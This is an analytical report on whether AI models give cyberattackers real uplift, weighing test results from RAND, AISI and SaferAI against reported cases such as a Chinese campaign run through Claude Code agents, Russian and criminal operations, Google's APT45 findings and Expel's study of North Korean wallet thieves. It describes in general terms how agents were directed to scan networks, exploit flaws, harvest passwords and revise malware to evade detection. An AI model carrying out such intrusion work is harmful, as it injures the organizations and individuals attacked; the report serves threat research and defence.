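If an operation takes 100 days of work and one stage takes 10, a model that does that stage perfectly and instantly saves at most 10 days. The team could then run about 11 percent more operations in the same time. A strong test result on a minor stage is therefore weak evidence of uplift, and a modest gain in building tools may help more.

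The rule assumes that the group could already do every stage. If no one on a team can write an exploit, the attack stops there, even if the rule counts that stage as only 10 percent of the costs. A model that can write one makes possible an operation that would not otherwise have happened. The experts also imagined a median security professional at Google doing the work, and a North Korean hacker has different strengths. Attackers may choose different operations when some stages become cheaper. If finding new flaws became nearly free, a group might stop writing to employees.

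The shares are rough because each attack had one or two main estimators. One attack, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, raised the average share for the attackers' final actions from 11.0 to 17.6 percent. None of the 13 attacks was a cryptocurrency theft, in which moving the money afterwards may be a large part of the cost.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 exercises chosen to match the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including only 1 of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40 percent) and least often at exploiting flaws (about 6 percent). In March 2025, thirteen months before Mythos Preview, they concluded that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale.

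### Estimates by expert judgement

Instead of costing each stage, the research organization SaferAI tried to estimate how much extra harm AI would cause. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each multiplies four numbers:

**Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

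They estimated every number first without AI, then with a model that could solve particular security exercises. An attack fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. An attack with five steps that each work half the time succeeds once in 32 attempts. If AI made one step certain to work, the attack would succeed once in 16, which doubles the expected harm. That step might take only 10 percent of the labor, so a calculation based on cost alone can badly understate the benefit when the step that usually fails takes little labor.

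The estimates come from judgement, since no one has data linking exercise scores to real attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, notes that the nuclear industry also relies on experts when the connections are too complex to calculate. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They made their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. The experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts.

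With the AI of late 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur phishing. It fell for espionage by the strongest states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. One explanation in the simulated experts' responses is that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the estimates they started from, which lowered the averages, so part of the fall may be an artifact.

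This does not show that AI makes elite hackers worse. In the one scenario with human estimates, the increase in harm that people estimated was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The human and simulated estimates were broadly similar for the chance that a step would work, but differed on quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and none of their scenarios involves a state stealing cryptocurrency. The method is still useful because people who disagree about uplift have to specify which of the four numbers they disagree about.

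### Adoption, defenders and friction

Many security researchers think these tests measure the wrong thing. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued that risk depends on how often attackers use a capability and how much damage they do with it, and that a model's test score covers only part of the first factor. Attackers adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, is easy to use or helps them evade defenses.

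Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. AI models could write convincing emails by 2023, but the FBI's complaint center saw no notable increase in reported phishing that year. Another monitoring group saw a sudden fall in phishing after a provider of free web domains shut down. They inferred that writing the email was probably never what held phishers back. This is a good argument about mass phishing, but it applies less well to Kimsuky, which writes to selected experts in a foreign language and whose emails would barely change a national total.

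They also asked three leading models from 2024 a set of 100 everyday technical questions that an attacker might ask. The models each answered at least 90 percent of them, and between a third and just over half of the answers were correct. The pair still rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up familiar techniques without letting attackers reach many more victims.

The lack of defenders is a bigger problem for the newer results. AISI's networks have no staff watching for intruders, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The simulated attack also starts after the attacker has got inside, so it leaves out the deception that begins most North Korean thefts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defenders to later tests.

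Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledged the best reply to their argument, that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so broad testing serves as an early warning. RAND's two studies, for example, showed that within months, attacks most people couldn't finish had become ones a beginner could delegate for a few dollars. Evidence from real break-ins arrives much later, after a victim notices, investigators work out what happened and someone decides to publish it.

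Lukošiūtė and Swanda also said they would worry more about a much more accurate open-weight model without safeguards, among other things. GLM-5.2 brings that condition closer, although AISI used different tests. But an early warning doesn't show who will act on it, and AI safety researchers have been wrong about this before. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to a decade of work on images altered to fool computer vision, which produced thousands of papers but no documented case of criminals using the papers' mathematical methods to do harm.

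### Novices, mid-skilled teams and TraderTraitor

The test results changed most for novices. In the RAND trial, novices using the chatbots of 2025 showed little detectable gain. With the agents of 2026, someone with no security training can probably break into a system with a known, unpatched flaw, which Sperisen and colleagues consider a reasonable assumption. North Korea already has trained hackers, so it would benefit mainly by putting recruits to work sooner. Those recruits would still need to find victims worth robbing and a way to cash out.

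A mid-skilled team may gain more in practice than a novice because it can tell when an agent is wrong. ARTEMIS raised false alarms that someone had to check, and weaker teams in the Hack The Box contest struggled to verify their agents' output. If ARTEMIS is a fair guide, a team that can do the checking could examine many networks at once for less than a third of a professional's hourly cost. The likely result is more break-ins at poorly defended companies, which tend to hold less money than a big exchange.

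The tests are least informative about a group like TraderTraitor. DeepMind's cost shares allow a rough estimate of how much labor AI could save it. If AI halved the work of researching targets and building tools, total labor would fall by about 28 percent and the same staff could run 38 percent more operations. But much of the time in a theft like Bybit's may be spent waiting for an employee to reply or for a large transfer, and an agent doesn't shorten that wait.

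Finding new software flaws could help TraderTraitor more than saving labor. A steady supply of flaws would let the group get into companies without fooling anyone, so the system-card tests on real software are more relevant to it than the tests on AISI's network. But those tests don't show how much a model adds to hackers who may already be able to find such flaws. To measure that, researchers would have to have experienced attackers target the same defended network with and without an agent, and none of these studies did.

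## AI agents and exploit research in observed operations, November 2025 to September 2026

Unlike controlled tests, real break-ins involve defenders and the choice of a victim. Until autumn 2025, most hackers whom AI companies caught had asked a model for advice and then done the work themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state group had let agents do most of the work. By September 2026 it had found spies, criminals and a lone activist working in a similar way. None of the hacking cases it published that September involves a North Korean group. The best evidence on North Koreans using AI to attack software comes from Google and concerns preparation more than break-ins.

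### A Chinese campaign run through agents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organizations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic concluded that the group, which it labels GTG-1002, was sponsored by the Chinese state. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that China does not support hacking.

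A person picked each target. Software the group had built then gave jobs to several copies of Claude, which mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. People stepped in at a few points to approve an attack, allow the use of stolen passwords or decide which data to keep.

Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings.

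That percentage describes who did the work, not how much labor the group saved. An agent may spend four hours on a job that a skilled person with an ordinary scanning tool would finish in one. The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the software that directed the agents. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part and said people had to do it, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

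Klein also estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, which comes closer to measuring uplift. If a single operator ran it, AI multiplied that person's output by about ten, before counting whoever built the software. That is a gain in output rather than a new capability, since ten people could have done the same.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers had breached at least 30 organizations, but that was the number of targets. Claude's output included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

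### What the critics doubted

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others check whether the same attackers have hit them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology companies and research labs. That may have helped defenders, but the public still had to rely on Anthropic's account.

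Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked which tasks AI had sped up and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. Anthropic did not estimate this counterfactual baseline beyond Klein's ten people. It did report that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already use. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought existing frameworks and scripts could have been about as efficient, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*.

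Other critics doubted that the models could do what Anthropic described. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could.

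Later evidence has weakened this objection. Within months, agents completed whole simulated attacks in tests by the British government and RAND. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), from researchers at Trend Micro, which doesn't make the model, also describes Claude Code being used in a real network. An unidentified group, possibly a China-aligned one, deployed it against an organization in Thailand. The agent scanned the internal network, tried well-known exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and collected passwords without a person directing each step. TrendAI did not say what the group gained.

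Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, a closely watched American model, when they could have built their own. She suspected they wanted to be seen. They may also simply have thought Claude was better at the job.

The campaign is therefore good evidence that agents could carry out much of a real intrusion by late 2025, but it shows little about how much more the group achieved by using them. It also doesn't show that this way of working was widespread. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* described hackers' use of agents as early experiments, not yet seen at scale and limited by poor reliability and operational risk. In February, Google still hadn't seen any state group gain a breakthrough capability. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, told CyberScoop that nobody had it all worked out.

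### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture of ordinary misuse than one spectacular case can. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts for which they had enough detail, summarized what each one did, and matched the activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

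| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening the victim's defenses | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most users wanted help with preparation, and few used Claude to make decisions inside a network they had already entered. About 80 percent used Claude Code, so using an agent did not distinguish the more dangerous accounts from the rest.

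Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. They added the ratings instead of multiplying them so that an account would still score above zero if, for example, nobody had identified a victim. The score therefore reflects how concerned Anthropic is about an account and does not predict whether an attack will work.

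The average score was 46.8. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between computers inside a network averaged 56.4, and no other technique was as strongly linked to a high score. The user's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of techniques an account used had a similarly weak correlation of 0.27. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues concluded that GTG-1002 stood out because of the software it built around the model, which let the agent link the stages of an attack by itself.

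Part of the result may come from how the researchers built the score. It includes the model's contribution to the harm and gives the most weight to activities such as moving through a network and stealing passwords, so accounts that did those things were bound to score higher. The weak link with skill is more informative, because the researchers removed skill from the score before testing that link.

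The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw a change in what people asked for. Searching a victim's network for user accounts became 8.9 percent more common and automated data theft 6.2 percent, while tool development fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent. This suggests a real but gradual move from preparing attacks to carrying them out.

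The 832 accounts all belonged to people who were caught, and one group may have held several of them. Anthropic also anonymized the data, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the accounts belonged to North Koreans.

### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers in these cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. The cases therefore show what hackers could do with models already some way behind the best.

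The Russian case was an espionage operation that Anthropic's evidence links to the group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. The hackers spied mainly on Ukrainian officials, European governments and drone makers. AI made them faster partly because their agents detected when security products had begun to recognize their malware, and revised it. Defenders normally slow an intruder each time they learn to detect one of its tools. Anthropic thinks a capable attacker could now outpace them, "at least in theory".

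The Russians' gain in depth is easier to see. After stealing a drone maker's vision software, they spent several days working out how the product was built, who supplied the parts and what the company had yet to announce. AI also helped them extract and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. This could be very useful to an intelligence service, because spies often steal more than they have time to read.

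Among criminals, the clearest gains were in speed and scale. Anthropic disrupted several users it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a loose group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them used a single stolen login to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software supplier, used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers, and later collected logins for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. Many of these criminals didn't understand the systems they had entered and relied on the model to work them out.

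The Chinese-speaking group probably worked from Changsha, and two of its members were undergraduates. It targeted about fifty organizations and ran a separate program to find unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. The program continued while the operators were away, and one part produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several flaws in one major security product, but only in its own lab. If the students did this without much outside help, it is the best sign in these cases that AI can provide a scarce skill as well as extra labor.

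A single French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media outlets and think tanks in Europe, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist also built a search site that exposed people connected to a political movement. Anthropic says campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators before AI.

Each operation was fast or broad, but Anthropic found that none depended on a technique new to defenders. The hackers relied on methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and attacks on unpatched devices. They also found new flaws, and the activist used an undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress against at least four sites. Defenders recognize the general method of such an attack, but they can't install a fix for a flaw nobody has reported.

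People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic also found that more autonomy did not mean more harm, since a person had directed every step in several of the most serious cases. It argues that agents reduce the cost of an attack but leave the potential payoff about the same, so attackers can profit from victims who previously weren't worth the trouble. As with the false job offers described earlier, those extra victims will tend to be poorer.

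The tasks that people still did themselves are the ones that matter most for North Korea. Its largest thefts depended on choosing the right exchange and then finding brokers to take the coins, and none of these cases shows an agent doing either.

### APT45 and known flaws

In February 2026 Google reported that UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, had used Gemini to research defense and security companies, including their technical jobs and salaries. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to get a reply. It also used the model to develop malware and research ways to exploit flaws. These uses were mostly better-organized versions of what Google had seen in 2025.

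In May 2026, Google reported that APT45, the North Korean group also called Andariel, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and check whether published exploits for them worked. Google thought this gave the group a stock of exploits that "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance".

This is one of the few public claims about what a North Korean group could not have done without AI. It is probably right about how APT45 would have chosen to spend its time, but may be wrong about what the state could have done. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trained hacker needs half a day to check one exploit. Checking 1,000 would take 500 working days, or about a year for two people. North Korea could assign those people if it considered the result important enough. Thousands of prompts may also cover far fewer than a thousand flaws, because the group asked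 about the same flaws repeatedly.

APT45 also worked on flaws that software makers already knew about. Exploits for those flaws work only on systems without the fix, but many owners are slow to install it. A stock of tested exploits would help a group attack in the days after a flaw becomes public, which would suit APT45's spying and its ransom attacks. But Google didn't report a break-in that used any of these exploits.

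The zero-day in the same report came from criminals, who planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular web-based tool for managing computers. The flaw let an attacker with a valid password get past the second login check. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

Google has high confidence that the criminals used AI to find the flaw and turn it into a working exploit, though it doesn't think they used Gemini. The code read like a textbook example and included an invented severity score. Those signs are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have spotted the flaw and asked for help with the rest. Google also noted that the flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic, which language models are good at finding and traditional scanning tools tend to miss.

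By September, Google was describing faster operations. A criminal group called TeamPCP used an AI coding tool to plan, build and run a login-theft campaign in less than six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). Google also found that UNC1069, the North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, had been using AI in more parts of its operations. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that Hultquist thought it safe to assume that every hacking group was using AI and had benefited. He is probably right, but it is unclear how much AI has helped them.

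### Effort and results

Thousands of prompts show that hackers are putting effort into AI, but not that anyone lost data or money. The table separates what each group tried to do from the results investigators reported.

| Group | What it attempted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state group GTG-1002, 2025 | Break-ins at about 30 organizations | A handful of successful intrusions |
| Russian espionage group | Operations against more than 20 organizations | Email from at least eight; more than 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
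| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | Operations against about 50 organizations | Data from an education company and a government agency; access to a retailer's systems |
| Suspected ShinyHunters members | Data theft and extortion | Data from several companies and from about 200 customers of one supplier |
| French-speaking activist | Break-ins at 42 organizations | Access to at least 14 |
| Criminals with a zero-day | A planned mass attack | None; Google may have prevented it |
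| North Korea's APT45 | Analysis of known flaws and testing of exploits | None |

The activist broke into about one in three of the targeted websites, but nobody knows how many of those the same person could have broken into without AI. A list of targets can also overstate the number of attempts, as the Russian figure does by including organizations that appeared only in the hackers' plans.

An AI company will also see hackers working on exploits before it sees any results. APT45 may have used its exploits months later, on victims who never learned how the hackers got in. The lack of published evidence that these exploits led to a break-in therefore doesn't show that the work was useless.

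### Why a missing group proves little

Anthropic's September 2026 hacking cases cover Russia, China, criminals and an activist, but no North Korean group. North Korean hackers may still have been using agents. Anthropic can see only how its own models are used, and Google saw North Koreans using Gemini in the same period. Anthropic also picked the cases it considered most notable, so it may have left out a North Korean group that did something more ordinary. A careful group may have escaped notice, or used stolen access that pointed to someone else.

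The absence of a published case is still some evidence that no North Korean group has run a theft through Claude. Anthropic wrote about North Korea's remote workers in August 2025, and if it had caught TraderTraitor running such an operation, it would almost certainly have published the case unless the police had asked it not to. Suppose someone thought there was a 50 percent chance that a North Korean group had run one, and that Anthropic would have caught and published half of such operations. The absence should then lower that person's estimate to 33 percent. If Anthropic would have caught and published only one in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 47 percent.

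In late October 2026, Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) described North Korean groups that were all expanding their use of AI, but to different degrees. Google argued in its next report, on November 16, that the use of agents in attacks had crossed a significant threshold. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyze stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks.

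### Whether skill still identifies an attacker

Anthropic argues from its cases that criminals and activists now have access to the same capabilities as governments, so investigators can no longer treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it. The activist's 14 victims, the students' zero-days and the weak link between skill and risk among the 832 accounts support this. Groups also no longer need to build their own frameworks for running agents, as GTG-1002 had to, because there are publicly available ones.

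The evidence does not establish the claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The Russian operators probably belonged to one of the most capable espionage groups in the world. One of the Changsha operators had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic can see what these operators asked Claude to do, but can only guess how well they would have done without it.

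If skill becomes a less useful clue to who is behind an attack, investigators still have other evidence. Klein said that Anthropic had linked GTG-1002 to China through the group's servers, behavior and choice of targets. The group also kept office hours and took weekends off. AI-written code can also contain clues. TrendAI found notes in Simplified Chinese in another hacking group's AI-written code, which hinted at where the operator came from.

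The evidence against North Korea comes mostly from how the thieves move the money, as with Bybit, rather than from their skill. They will still need to cash out stolen coins, so this evidence should remain about as useful as before. Telling one North Korean unit from another was already difficult. TrendAI suggests that separate cells may share malware while each raises its own money. If they also shared an AI model, their work would look even more alike.

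The larger risk is that investigators will blame North Korea for other people's thefts. Few groups used to be able to carry out a complicated theft from a big exchange, so the difficulty of an attack helped narrow the list of suspects. If more criminals can now do this, relying on difficulty will lead to more mistakes. Chainalysis had already removed several large thefts from its North Korean total for 2023. An investigator who attributes a criminal gang's AI-assisted theft to North Korea would overstate both how much the country stole and how much AI helped it.

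## A low-skilled group stealing with commercial AI tools, early 2026

In April 2026 the security company Expel published a study of North Korean thieves who used AI in much of their work. Investigators rarely get evidence from both the victims' side and the AI provider's side of the same operation, but Expel got some of each. It gained access to the thieves' own records, and OpenAI told it roughly what the thieves had asked ChatGPT. Hutchins (2026), in *Inside Lazarus*, calls the group HexagonalRodent.

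HexagonalRodent steals from software developers who work on blockchain projects. Its members pose as recruiters or advertise jobs at companies they invented. They ask applicants to complete a coding test, as many real employers do, but the test contains malware that copies passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from the applicant's computer. Unlike TraderTraitor, the group does not seem to go after big exchanges, and Expel saw no attempt to move from a victim's computer into a company's network.

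### Inside the operation

In October 2025 Expel found the malware on a customer's network and traced it to the hackers' servers. Some of these servers hosted web pages through which the hackers controlled infected computers and sorted what they had stolen. A browser has to download part of a page's code to display it, so Hutchins could, without logging in, rebuild the pages with made-up data and see how they looked to the hackers.

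One page listed wallets and their balances by team and by team member, but offered no way to spend the coins. Each team had a single login that showed only its own members, while an administrator could see everyone. Hutchins concluded that managers used the page to track their staff's performance, as managers of North Korea's remote workers do. Then the hackers misconfigured the system, exposing the database behind the page, and Expel obtained the raw data.

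The database covered six numbered teams and 31 campaign labels. If each label belongs to one person, the group has 31 operators, but Hutchins is not certain that it does. The Record's *North Korean hackers siphon more than $12 million from crypto users* left out this caveat and reported 31 hackers as fact. Koike's *StoatWaffle, malware used by WaterPlum* supports the team structure, since it also describes numbered teams among North Korea's false recruiters. One of them, Team 8, mainly used OtterCookie, which is among HexagonalRodent's malicious programs, and HexagonalRodent also has a Team 8.

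Expel has high confidence that the group works for the North Korean state, and medium-high confidence that it is part of Famous Chollima. The group uses three malicious programs that security companies widely attribute to North Korea, but several North Korean groups share them, so they don't identify a particular team. Coins from at least 13 of the wallets also ended up at an address that investigators already knew North Korea operated. Those 13 are only about one in 2,000 of the wallets in the database, but a gang that had merely copied the malware would have had no reason to send stolen coins there.

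### Why $12 million is an upper bound

Between January 1 and March 31, 2026, HexagonalRodent collected the details of 26,584 wallets from 2,726 infected systems. The wallets held up to $12 million, which is not the same as the amount stolen. The Record's headline says "more than $12 million", but the article correctly says "up to".

The managers' page recorded the wallets' public addresses, which anyone can use to look up a balance, but not the private keys needed to spend the coins, so Expel could not tell which wallets the thieves could open. Many owners also used hardware devices that keep the key off the computer, which would probably have stopped the thieves even if they controlled the computer.

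Expel tried to work out the real losses but gave up because the wallets held thousands of kinds of token on many blockchains and the thieves mostly moved coins to new addresses. The known North Korean address has received over $1.1 million since 2023, about $500,000 of it in a single month, but Hutchins does not know whether all of that came from this campaign. The group may also have taken money that the page never listed, for instance by using stolen passwords to get into victims' exchange accounts.

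The table shows what the campaign would have earned if the thieves had emptied wallets holding all, half, or a tenth of the total value. The half and the tenth are invented for illustration.

| Share of the $12 million stolen | Taken in three months | Per infected system | Yearly rate | Yearly rate per campaign label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $12 million | $4,400 | $48 million | $1.5 million |
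| Half | $6 million | $2,200 | $24 million | $774,000 |
| One tenth | $1.2 million | $440 | $4.8 million | $155,000 |

Even the highest yearly figure, $48 million, is 2.4 percent of Chainalysis' total for North Korean thefts in 2025. At that rate, HexagonalRodent would need about 31 years to match the $1.5 billion that TraderTraitor took from Bybit.

The campaign looks like a sensible use of workers who can't rob an exchange. If each label stands for one operator, HexagonalRodent's operators could have beaten the remote workers' quota of $120,000 a year even if they stole only a tenth of what they found. Hutchins suspects that the group began as fraudulent remote workers and switched to malware, although he found no sign that it still places people in jobs. He thinks layoffs in the technology industry have probably made remote jobs harder to get, which would push workers towards theft. He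 also thinks the layoffs have left more developers desperate enough to trust a recruiter.

The amount stolen per machine may understate what an infected developer is worth to the hackers. In March 2026 someone used an add-on for a popular code editor to spread malware, and Expel had already tied the server involved to HexagonalRodent. Nine days before the attack came to light, the group's malware had infected a person with the same full name as the add-on's developer. Expel had not seen the group attack anyone through a supplier before. Hutchins thinks the hackers may have looked through the passwords they had stolen for something useful.

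Among other small thefts in the same period, North Korean hackers reportedly took about $100,000 from the wallet company Zerion. HexagonalRodent would have had to empty every wallet on about 23 average machines to steal that much.

### The September advisory

On September 18, Japan's National Police Agency (2026) joined American, Australian and German agencies to publish an advisory about WaterPlum, another name for North Korea's fake recruiters. The advisory drew on Japanese police investigations and information from companies. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) reports the agencies' finding that WaterPlum infected at least 30,000 devices and took funds or credentials from about 7,000 wallets between December 2025 and July 2026. *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m* (Mascellino, 2026) puts the total stolen at $10.7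 million.

That works out to about $360 per device and $16 million a year. If HexagonalRodent is part of WaterPlum, as Hutchins's attribution implies, the agencies' total should include its thefts. At a steady pace, all of WaterPlum would have stolen about $4 million in the three months that Expel studied, so HexagonalRodent probably stole no more than about a third of the $12 million in Expel's figure.

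This estimate is rough, because the agencies could count only the thefts they knew about, and victims may not report a theft or know how it happened. Expel found almost four times as many wallets in one part of WaterPlum as the agencies found in the whole of it, presumably because Expel counted every wallet the hackers had listed, whether or not they could open it.

The advisory also places WaterPlum, the group behind the false recruiters, under the 313 General Bureau of the ruling party's Munitions Industry Department, according to Starks (2026), in *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers*. TraderTraitor belongs to the RGB instead, so evidence that AI helped the false recruiters is weak evidence that it also helped the teams behind the largest thefts.

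The agencies found that WaterPlum's hackers and the remote workers had used the same internet addresses, and that some people did both jobs. But Greig describes AI being used only by remote workers in job interviews, to swap faces, speak with Japanese pronunciation and translate. He mentions no case of AI helping WaterPlum infect a device or empty a wallet. He reports that the hackers kept their access to victims' computers in the hope that other technology companies would hire the victims. A small theft from a developer could therefore lead to a much larger one from the developer's new employer.

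### What the group used AI for

Expel's own data showed that HexagonalRodent used ChatGPT and Cursor, a code editor with AI models built into it. The evidence for particular uses of these tools ranges from very good to nonexistent.

| Purpose | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Writing two new hacking tools | Some of the hackers' own prompts, which they leaked by accident | Strong |
| Checking their coding tests for signs of malware | Signs that several members had asked American AI models to do this | Fairly strong; the motive is an inference |
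| Building company websites | One site's files came from the servers of Anima, an AI web-design service | Strong for the use of AI, moderate for the link to this group |
| Creating fake executives | Portraits that Hutchins judged to be AI-generated | Moderate |
| Writing the program that loads the main malware | Long, formal comments and emojis in the code | Weak |
| Writing to applicants | None published | None |
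| Writing the main malware | None | None |

The leaked prompts are the best evidence. They record someone asking for the tools that Expel then found, which leaves almost no doubt that a model wrote that code. But Hutchins describes both tools as still in development, so they can't have added much to the wallets collected by the end of March.

Evidence from style is much weaker. Hutchins points out that malware authors rarely write comments and hardly anyone adds emojis when typing code by hand, whereas some AI tools do both freely, but he says these traces are "not a smoking gun". A hacker could have copied the code from someone who used AI. The absence of such traces is equally weak evidence that AI wasn't used. A careful hacker could have deleted the comments, and the group's main malware went through software that scrambles code and strips out comments, so Expel could not have seen signs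 of AI in it even if a model had written every line. Konni, another North Korean hacking group, also reportedly used AI-written malware in this period, and the same standards apply to that report.

The websites and executives are harder to assess because Hutchins had to show both that they were made with AI and that they belonged to HexagonalRodent. He could not confirm that the Anima site belonged to the group, although the company it advertised had distributed two of the group's malicious programs. He tied a second site to the group because it shared a server with the group's malware, but the published evidence does not show how that site was made. For some of the executives, the hackers used stolen photographs of real people, which did not require AI.

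Hutchins publishes no evidence that the group used AI to write to applicants, although that is the most obvious use for a chatbot. The group may well have used ChatGPT to write many of the messages, since it had accounts and a reason to use them.

The group was also interested in AI before the campaign. Anthropic reported in 2025 that North Korean hackers had registered Claude accounts, probably to improve the same three malicious programs, among other things. Anthropic recognized the hackers and banned the accounts before they sent any prompts, so they got no help from Claude on those accounts.

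### Expel's reading and OpenAI's reply

Hutchins argues that AI helps explain how an unsophisticated group ran such a productive campaign. He had previously argued that AI would not make malware much easier to write. A language model reproduces what is common in its training data, he reasoned, so it should tend to suggest well-documented methods, which security products already recognize, and only a skilled author would know which suggestions to reject.

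HexagonalRodent partly changed Hutchins's mind. The group attacks people on their own computers, which lack the monitoring that companies pay for, so its malware did not have to be hard to detect. Hutchins calls it "neither novel nor particularly evasive", but effective. His claim that most personal computers run no protection against malware is an overstatement, because Windows comes with its own. In the few cases where an applicant opened the test on a work computer, the company's security products raised no immediate alarm either. Hutchins attributes this to luck, because the malware happened to resemble programs that developers run every day.

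OpenAI told Expel that it had found "limited ChatGPT usage" by the group, with a small number of accounts asking about subjects that have legitimate uses, such as recovering passwords, securing servers, fixing code and regaining access to crypto wallets. It said its models had refused the more openly malicious requests or steered them towards safer answers. It did not identify "any novel capabilities", the same conclusion it had reached about the Korean-language malware accounts in October 2025.

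The two accounts are compatible because each party saw a different part of the work. OpenAI could read what the hackers typed into ChatGPT. It was much less likely to recognize anything they did through Cursor, which offers models from several developers, and it would not have seen a website they built with Anima. Cursor told Expel that it had blocked the user and the internet addresses involved and was talking to other model providers. Cursor has not said what the hackers asked for. If they wrote most of their code in Cursor, OpenAI would expect to find only light use of ChatGPT.

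Expel saw the group's tools, fake companies and list of wallets, but not how long they took to make or how well the group would have done without AI. Hutchins infers the group's lack of skill from its simple tools and careless mistakes, such as leaking its own prompts. These are reasonable signs, though a capable team in a hurry might show the same ones.

OpenAI and Hutchins also asked different questions. OpenAI asked whether its models had added a novel capability, while Hutchins asked whether AI had helped an unskilled group run a profitable campaign. Neither could observe how the group would have done without AI, but there is some evidence about this.

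### The campaign without AI

Most of what HexagonalRodent needed already existed. Two of its three main programs had been in use since about 2023, and hackers began using the third, OtterCookie, in September 2024 (Motoda and Koike, 2025, *Additional Features of OtterCookie Malware Used by WaterPlum*). Hutchins cannot tell whether AI helped write the originals, but other North Korean groups use versions of the same malware, so HexagonalRodent may have received it from colleagues.

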